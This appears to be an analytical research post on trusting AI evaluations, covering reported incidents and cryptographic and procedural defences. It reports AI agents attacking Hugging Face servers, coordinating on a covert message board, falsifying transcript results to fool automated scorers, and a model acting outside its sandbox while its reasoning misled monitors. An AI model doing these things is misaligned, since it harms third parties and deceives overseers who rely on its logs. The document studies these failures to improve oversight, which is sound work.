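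The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and involved about 700 agents. By OpenAI's account, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the agents spent nearly all their effort making their flags look legitimate.

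OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the theft of solutions, but the two accounts are closer than this difference suggests. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, so the exact balance between the two motives is uncertain.

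Even perfect logs don't help detect problems unless someone reads them and understands what they show. OpenAI's records contained early signs of trouble, but the staff who saw them didn't grasp their importance. On 27 June, an alert led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

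### What the agents altered and why

An agent that already had the flag could falsify the transcript to show a legitimate success that never happened, or to remove the evidence that it had seen the flag earlier. Agents made some progress toward faking a success. METR found false results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, and most looked like simple tests of whether a false result would appear in the record.

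The agents edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from another source, as METR notes in its summary of the investigation. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing an entry already in its transcript.

The 7% figure may not hold for all runs, because METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, where the tampering techniques were available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if none of the others altered anything, the share for all runs would be below 1%. Among the agents it studied, METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, because its AI classifier missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. At least 20% of these agents expressed a clear interest in tampering. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%.

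Tampering that left no trace would be missing from all these counts. METR thinks this probably didn't happen on any scale, because the gap between crude tests and a flawless forgery is large and it would have expected to find some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable for agents that developed their techniques together and posted the results on a shared board, but it would be much weaker for a single capable model working alone.

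The agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, which helped investigators understand what they were doing. For reasons METR couldn't establish, the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read this reasoning. A separate search for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning found none. Integrity had therefore failed in places where the reasoning was still frank. Investigators can't count on this in future, since Forlini reports that OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning much more closely, and later models may know this.

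A few false test results would hardly change an average over 1,300 transcripts, but they matter more for claims about rare events. If evaluators can't trust 7% of their transcripts, finding no failures in the other 93% isn't enough to establish a failure rate below 7%. The evaluators would also have to show that the false entries in the suspect transcripts were harmless, as METR did by looking at what the agents had altered.

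The agents wanted to deceive a model that reads a transcript and judges how the agent behaved. This is also worrying, because many alignment evaluations, including Petri's, get their scores in much the same way. OpenAI's test had no such scorer, so nobody knows whether the techniques would have fooled one, and some agents doubted that they would.

False records eventually became a problem for the agents too. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. In response, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. Evaluators can use related techniques to detect tampering with their own logs.

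### Two accounts of who saw the false entries

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, and the reports seem to contradict each other on one point. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR writes that agents used their technique to "alter outputs in our actual transcripts", which came from OpenAI.

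Both can be right about graders. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't use a model to check transcripts for cheating, so a false entry couldn't have misled one. But this results from how OpenAI set up the test, and it isn't evidence that the logs would have withstood tampering if a grader had relied on them.

The claim about monitors is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the software saved it, which would agree with what METR found. In that case, the log accurately recorded a false result, which could mislead a monitor just as easily as an edited entry. Or OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record that the agents couldn't reach, which would be real protection. OpenAI doesn't say which record it means.

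OpenAI had reviewed drafts of METR's report, so it probably knew about the 96 transcripts when it made this claim. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report, so it couldn't respond. METR's account deserves more weight here because it gives a count, describes examples and concerns records that outsiders examined. Unless OpenAI shows that its monitors use a different source, readers should assume that a monitor working from the same transcripts would have seen some false results.

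Both reports found that the agents' tampering was aimed at automated graders, with little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' intentions, but an investigator who reads the altered transcript still gets a false result.

### The conditions of METR's investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The parties agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that the report marks every redaction important to METR's conclusions.

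OpenAI also chose the official period, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier message boards, which agents had used during training since May, and later attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and both Forlini and METR's summary give only this shorter period.

The end date limits what METR can conclude about integrity. By 19 July, agents had gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems, and METR can't rule out that some of them then edited old transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after those attacks. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because they had little reason to, but it had no transcripts from the later period to check.

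METR's understanding of the incident changed a great deal as it received more data. During its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR learned only during that visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some results. It had also added a search for tampering, so the larger dataset may not be the only reason for the discovery.

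To estimate how much was still missing, METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages from the board to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 of them. It linked another six to an agent in its dataset but not to a recorded action, and it couldn't trace the last one. METR concluded that its dataset included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages with a recorded action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

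It's impossible to tell from the sample whether the missing activity was ordinary. METR attributes much of it to container resets and transcripts that ended early. METR had no recorded times for individual actions, so it estimated them from clues in the transcripts and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The order of events is therefore clearer within a single transcript than across hundreds of agents.

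A more serious limit is that people read only a small part of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran Sol, and the rest ran an internal research model. METR couldn't query the internal model, so it couldn't rerun that model from edited transcripts to test what had caused its behaviour.

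The analysis agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

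METR didn't catch Sol lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. The same weakness could affect both the conduct being investigated and the investigation. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have made a shared weakness less likely, though it wouldn't have ruled out ordinary errors.

The finding that tampering occurred is fairly secure despite these limits, because once an analysis agent has pointed out a false result, a person can confirm it by reading the surrounding transcript. The finding that nothing subtler occurred is weaker, because it assumes that unreliable agents would have noticed anything subtler in an incomplete record. METR argues convincingly that it couldn't have done a comparable investigation without AI help in the time it had. A slower investigation, with more people and full access to the later records, would be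 better evidence of whether anything subtler occurred.

### Written reasons and real causes

A complete, unaltered transcript can still mislead a reader who takes the model's explanations at face value. Anthropic did this in July 2026, then withdrew its claims about what its models had believed.

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is text that a model produces before it acts. It can help the model even when it is incomplete. Anthropic cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models don't always write down all their reasoning. Reading the reasoning and asking follow-up questions both assume that the model can identify why it acted and reports this honestly.

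Researchers can test this assumption by changing the stated reason and watching what happens to the action. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript did this, and simple arithmetic shows how far the two came apart. Without added evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns and acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. Suppose that it acted only when it didn't express this doubt. To reach 45% overall, it would have had to act in about half of the other reruns:

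0.45 / 0.89 ≈ 51%

With added evidence of a real network, only 12% of reruns were free of the doubt, so the rate of action should have fallen to about 6% (0.12 × 51%), but it stayed at about 45%. At this point in the run, the model's written belief evidently had little effect on what it did.

Some of this gap could have an innocent explanation. A model can mention that a target might be real while still thinking it probably isn't. The model's beliefs may also have had some influence on its actions that only very strong evidence revealed, since an unambiguous statement did make it give up its original route. The experiment still rules out the explanation that the model acted only when it had no doubts.

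Anthropic also paused the original transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility rose to about 88% around the time the model committed to its plan. It fell to about 15% within about 200 more actions and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened.

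After software replaced the model's history with a summary for the second time, the share of answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect rose from near zero to about 40%, then settled at around 30%. The model was still in the same environment but had a different account of its own past. This suggests that its earlier certainty came partly from its accumulated reasoning, although the first summary had no such effect.

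One of the exchanges in which Mythos 5 backed away from an admission of possible harm points to the same conclusion. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance that its target was real, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although the question contained no new evidence.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic didn't find evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and people also talk themselves into convenient beliefs. But a sincere, biased explanation can mislead an evaluator as much as a lie can, by making recklessness look like a misunderstanding that a clearer prompt would fix.

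Despite these results, Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Edited reruns are imperfect too, and tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can produce false explanations. Agreement between several methods is therefore better evidence than the result of any single method.

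### Confessions and excuses

The OpenAI agents' reasoning was useful because they wrote plainly about their plans to cheat. Mythos 5's reasoning was much less useful because it mostly gave reasons why no harm could result. This difference suggests that evaluators should give more weight to a written admission of wrongdoing than to an innocent explanation.

An excuse that reckless and honestly mistaken models would both often give is weak evidence of which kind of model gave it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model attacked a real system, and an evaluator initially thinks it is equally likely to be reckless or honestly mistaken. If in 70% of such runs a reckless model writes that the target is simulated, and in 90% a mistaken one does, then reading this excuse should lower the evaluator's probability of recklessness only from 50% to about 44%. But if in 20% of runs a reckless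 model writes that the target is real and out of bounds and then continues anyway, and in 1% a mistaken one does, then reading that should raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, just as it can mislead a human reader. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have caught all of them except the attack by Mythos 5, where the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught these behaviours reliably.

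The model's reasoning can mislead the monitor in a control evaluation even when the record the monitor receives is complete and true. Developers could measure this effect by giving a monitor the same transcripts with and without the reasoning and checking how many more harmful runs it flags when the reasoning is absent.

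## Technical ways to check the assumptions

Evaluators can check at least some of the five premises. They can find out in minutes whether two copies of a model are identical. A developer can also prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, but the proof takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer did. Every check still requires trusting someone or something, such as the person who holds a key or the company that made a chip.

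### Hashes and signatures on model files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a developer and a user compute the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file.

An impostor can still post a fake model together with the fake's correct hash. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

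Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A model usually consists of many files, so one signature covers them all:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs the list.
3. The user checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.
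4. The user recomputes the hashes from the files on their own disk. If any of them differs from the list, the model fails.

The check is quick, since hashing a 140-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes just over two minutes. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025.

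Signing helps verify the identity and integrity parts of the premise about weights. If LMArena had published a hash of the Llama 4 Maverick it ranked, anyone could have seen that it differed from the one Meta released. But a signature on a backdoored model is as valid as one on a clean model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

The timing of the signature also matters. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an OpenSSF podcast interview, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint. If the developer signed only at publication, the corrupted weights would carry a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that any change in between shows up as two different hashes.

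An insider with access to the signing key could sign a model that the company never approved. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log of signing events that would expose this, provided someone at the company reads it.

Comparing hashes can't distinguish a compressed model from a sabotaged one, because rounding the weights also changes the hash completely. The developer can sign a further statement that one model is a compressed version of another. It can also sign a test score. The signature shows who claimed the score and that nobody has altered the claim, but the score may still be wrong.

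People who use a closed model through an API cannot hash its weights. They can run statistical tests on the service, but these need a trusted reference. A developer can still publish the hash of the checkpoint it tested, so that an inspector who later gets access to the servers can check whether the deployed model matches.

### Checking the prompt and the network

A system prompt is also a file, so the same method works. Evaluators can record the prompt's hash in every run, and the operator can compare it with the live prompt's hash every minute. OpenSSF plans to extend signing to the instruction files that AI agents read, and Maruseac expects this to require very few changes to the software.

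Comparing the hash of the prompt in use with the approved hash every minute would have flagged the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 almost at once. Whoever got around xAI's review process might also have been able to approve the new hash, so the alert should go to someone who can't edit the prompt. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret should add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, since outsiders could otherwise hash their guesses and look for a match.

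A matching hash shows that the prompt is the same, but not that it is true. "You do not have internet access" has the same hash whether the network is open or closed. Evaluators have to test the network separately:

1. They set up a server of their own on the public internet.
2. They run a script that contacts the server from a machine that is online. This attempt must succeed, or the script is broken.
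3. They run the same script inside the sandbox, where every attempt must fail.
4. They repeat the test during long runs and watch the server for unexpected contact.

Running the script takes minutes and would probably have revealed the open network behind Anthropic's four incidents before any model started work. But it only covers the routes it was written to test. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that the evaluators had provided on purpose, so evaluators should also check whether one sandbox can leave a message that another can read.

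### Tamper-evident logs

Evaluators can make later edits to a transcript detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next entry's hash.

| Entry | What the log records | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the model to tidy a folder | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | The model deletes a file | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | The model reports that it has finished | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |

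Suppose someone changes entry 2 so that the model appears to have renamed the file. Entry 2 no longer matches h₂, and replacing h₂ makes h₃ wrong. But the hash function is public, so they can recompute both hashes and the log will look consistent. The chain exposes the change only if someone else already has the original h₃ or the forger can't produce a valid signature on the new one.

The signing key must be out of the tested agent's reach, because an agent that has the key can rewrite all three entries and sign the result. The key should be on a separate machine that the agent can't control and that carries out and records the agent's actions. The machine can also replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one, so that someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries.

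A hash chain doesn't prevent omissions. If someone drops the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. Evaluators can send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party at regular intervals, which limits undetected changes to the period since the last message. They can also register each run with that party before it starts, so that nobody can discard a bad one without detection.

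Chaining the log would have settled whether OpenAI's agents edited old transcripts late in the Hugging Face incident, which METR couldn't rule out. A log kept outside the containers would also have survived their resets. But chaining wouldn't have exposed the tool results that agents falsified, because the log would have recorded them as it received them.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) goes further by making an agent log every action before it happens. One component prompts the model for its next action and writes the proposal to a shared log. Checkers, which may be fixed rules or other models, add votes on whether the action is safe. Another component then adds a decision to proceed or abort. An "executor" carries out the action only after a decision to proceed, then records the result.

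Each component may add only certain types of entry. The executor runs code that the model wrote, so it isn't allowed to add votes or decisions, and it should run on separate infrastructure from the components that add them. In the experiments, the executor and those components were only separate processes, which is a weaker barrier.

Logging added little overhead. A 30-second task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of them the system prompt, and running the model took most of the time. The checkers can add more overhead. On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, a rule-based checker reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%. Adding a second, AI-based checker restored most of the usefulness lost to the rules, but the agent took 82% longer than it did with no defence. An AI derived the rules from that model's earlier runs on the benchmark,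 so the result is weak evidence about new attacks.

LogAct still depends on the executor to report accurately. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful action could alter the executor so that it misreports everything it does afterwards. The log would then still show correctly what the system approved, but its record of what happened would be false. Investigators could catch this by comparing the log with the systems the agent acted on, for example by checking whether a file still exists.

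### Secure hardware

Hashes and logs don't establish which model a server is running. Some processors can provide evidence of this by running a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without showing the developer the questions:

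1. The enclave starts from published software, and the hardware computes hashes of that software and of its own firmware.
2. The enclave creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs the hashes and the public half of the key with a secret that nobody should be able to extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key, and the hashes against the published software.
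4. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, code and questions, and this goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the tested one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its test result.

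Attestation supports the assumption about infrastructure and links the tested weights to the deployed ones. It can also cover the system prompt if the hardware measures it. It provides no evidence about backdoors or hostile web pages, because a compromised model can run in an enclave whose hardware works correctly.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

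| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the overhead came from having no GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for ordinary processors without the enclave. Its table implies that using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support secure execution, but at the time this protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which large models need.

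The model answered 58.9% of general-knowledge questions correctly when run at higher precision on the GPU, compared with 51.4% in the enclave. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but a reader still has to judge whether the compressed model's safety results apply to the original.

Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype, this was Amazon, which also ran the servers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the vendor's keys and firmware have to be secure and that the chip must not leak secrets through side effects such as timing. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of several widely used secure processors. AI providers often have that access or rent their servers from a company that does, so attestation offers the least protection against the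 AI provider, the party it is most often meant to check.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several vendors' hardware. Requiring two vendors' enclaves to agree makes a false result less likely, but it also adds another place where the weights or the questions could leak. If each enclave has an independent 2% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is almost 4%. Developers may be reluctant to take that risk with valuable weights.

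### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs for test results:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The developer runs public test questions through the model.
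3. A program produces a proof that the weights behind the commitment give these answers.
4. Anyone can check the proof and score the answers without seeing the weights.

Checking can be much faster than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If a developer claims that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

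A × (B × r) = C × r

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 10), both sides equal (239, 543). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the right-hand side would be (239, 553) and the claim would fail the test. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this test takes 75 million. If the verifier picks each number in r at random from two billion possibilities, a false C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

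Modern proof systems extend this kind of random test to the whole computation, and the commitment lets the verifier apply it without having the weights. The prover mixes random numbers into whatever it has to reveal, which hides the underlying values.

Generating a proof is much slower than checking one, though proof generation has sped up quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* presented a competing system the same month.

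| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 | No |

According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model ordinarily takes to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026) gives a similar range in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

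These speeds are practical for some tests. By default, a FlashProve proof covers the single most likely next token after up to 1,024 tokens of text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. A test of 3,000 such questions would take up to about 7.7 hours on one GPU. Alignment evaluations with long conversations would take longer to prove. At Sable's speed, 3,000 runs of 16,384 tokens each would take about two weeks on one GPU, even for a model much smaller than the leading ones.

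The proofs leave out things that matter for alignment tests. Solberg notes that FlashProve's check accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one, so a dishonest developer could cut a reply off just before it turned harmful. Sable proves the entire reply, including why it stopped. Neither system can show that a tool's output was true, since the proof takes that output as input. If another model scores the answers, its scoring also needs a proof.

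Both systems also prove the behaviour of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from machine to machine. On a standard set of texts, Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's copy differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts. Unless the provider serves the whole-number copy to customers, a proven safety result, like a test of a compressed model, describes a slightly different model from the one customers use.

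Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid this by proving a random sample of the computation that the server actually performed. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

A dishonest provider could keep trying until it got a lucky sample, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Catching a provider that falsifies half the work then takes 105 samples in each of three categories. Catching one that falsifies a tenth takes 691 in each, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. But if it sent even one entire request to a cheaper model, the proof for that answer would fail, whereas statistical tests can miss rare substitutions.

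Song's commitment also includes the system prompt, which the provider can keep hidden from customers but can't change without publishing a new commitment. This is the strongest check so far on whether the tested and deployed prompts match, but the full system has produced proofs only for small models. One proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. The mathematical argument that this version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

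None of these proofs covers how the weights were produced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses training, and reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Those times are for a 512-token challenge and exclude the commitment to the weights, which takes more than two minutes per billion parameters. Even a complete proof of training would show only that the developer followed a procedure on certain data, so it would still be valid if an outsider had secretly added 250 poisoned documents to that data.

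### Who checks the checker

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described an attack on compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into software a computer can run. His altered compiler inserted a back door whenever it compiled the program that handles logins. It also added the alteration to any new version of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete the attack from the source code, and someone who read all of it would find nothing wrong.

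The same objection applies to every check on an evaluation. A hash comparison relies on the program that computes the hashes, and attestation relies on the chip. FlashProve's designers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, but Solberg points out that they only tested the programs that run the protocol and did not prove them correct. The problem is closer to Thompson's example when AI models write a company's code, because the model under test may have helped write the software that checks it.

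Evaluators can't eliminate this regress, but they can shift their trust to parties who don't share the developer's interest. David A. Wheeler described a way to do this for compilers in 2005. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler, uses the result to compile the same code again, and compares the final output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. If they match, either the suspect compiler is faithful to its source code or both compilers contain the same trick.

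For an AI evaluation, a university could store the log's hashes, two rival manufacturers could supply the chips, and a separate team could write the software that checks the proofs. CoSAI makes a similar point about signatures, noting that attackers would have to compromise several systems to hide their involvement, such as the one that builds the model and the one that issues the keys.

Parties with separate interests can still fail together if they all use the same software, because they share its flaws. OpenSSF publishes its signing specification separately from its own software so that others can implement it in other programming languages. Maruseac presents this mainly as a convenience, but it also means that a bug in one implementation needn't affect the others.

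It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because ordinary mistakes caused several of the known failures. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, would not have prevented the open network in Anthropic's tests.

| Premise | Cheap check | Strong check | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered weights | Compare signed hashes of the tested and released files | Proof of training, with checks on the data | The key holder and whoever chose the data |
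| Honest inference infrastructure | Run statistical tests with ordinary-looking prompts | Attestation, or a proof for each answer | The reference model, the chip maker or the proof software |
| Trusted system prompt | Compare hashes of the tested and live prompts, and test whether the network is closed | Commitment to the prompt in each answer's proof | Whoever wrote the prompt, and any network route nobody tried |
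| Benign retrieval | Save and hash every page the model reads | Invented pages in tests, and rules outside the model that block unsafe actions in use | The authors of pages the model has yet to read, and whoever wrote the rules |
| Faithful logging | Count the runs and chain the entries | Signatures from a separate machine, with hashes stored by an outside party | The machine that carries out actions and reports the results |

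## What outside reviewers still take from the developer

Attestation and cryptographic proofs of whole evaluations are still mostly prototypes, so outside reviewers of closed models rely mainly on what the developer provides, usually access to the model, a selection of documents and answers from staff. Each of these lets reviewers verify part of the five premises, but they have to trust the developer for the rest.

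| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can check | What stays on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model through an API | How it responds to prompts and documents that the reviewer wrote | Which weights answered, whether the server altered anything, and whether a hidden system prompt came first |
| Selected transcripts and internal documents | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from them | Whether the selection is complete and the logs are faithful |
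| Staff answers | Whether they agree with one another and with the documents | Whether staff are honest and know the facts, especially about training |

Benign retrieval depends least on the developer, since reviewers can write the documents for their own tests.

The developer usually also has the right to redact the published review. The reviewer still knows what was redacted, but the public then has to trust the reviewer as well as the developer.

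### A checklist of ten assumptions

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted risk report, a draft of its internal review of that report, and sample data from alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend.

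The checklist is close to a written list of trust assumptions. Anthropic had to state, for example, whether it could confirm that no training had silently reduced the model's dangerous capabilities, and that the API gave METR the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. But no item specifically covers whether an outsider could have altered the weights, whether the logs were complete, or whether customers got the checkpoint that Anthropic had tested. Some items cover only what the developer knows. A developer that had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, for instance, could honestly confirm that it had "no known reasons" to think that test results would be misleading.

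METR can't publish Anthropic's answers, but it explains how it tried to check them. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers. METR could contact these volunteers and other staff privately. By the time it published, it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If 20% of the staff with relevant knowledge knew an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one of the knowledgeable staff at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

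One answer did turn out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make it look more innocent than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests bad faith. The staff who filled in the checklist apparently didn't have all the facts, which is a good reason for reviewers to ask how the developer knows something as well as whether it is true.

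METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although those estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability.

### Low risk, on changing grounds

METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 that the risk was low, and it reached the same conclusion in four more reviews in 2026. Its reasons have come to depend less on the evidence Anthropic presents.

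METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise tests and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

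In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff, but METR found that the survey summary had counted a missing response as a negative one, a mistake that is hard to spot without the underlying responses. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, supported it. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report.

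Public experience with a model is useful because the developer doesn't control it. A customer who sees strange behaviour can report it without asking permission. But this evidence is available only after release, and it doesn't exist for models that a company uses only internally.

The October 2026 review is the most critical of the series. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The last is that there is little risk of someone having deliberately engineered misalignment into them, which is close to the provenance part of the premise about weights. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that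 the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So Anthropic's good alignment test results contributed little to the verdict, which was based mainly on the models' limited capabilities. Such a verdict needs revisiting whenever the models improve, and by late 2026 they were improving quickly.

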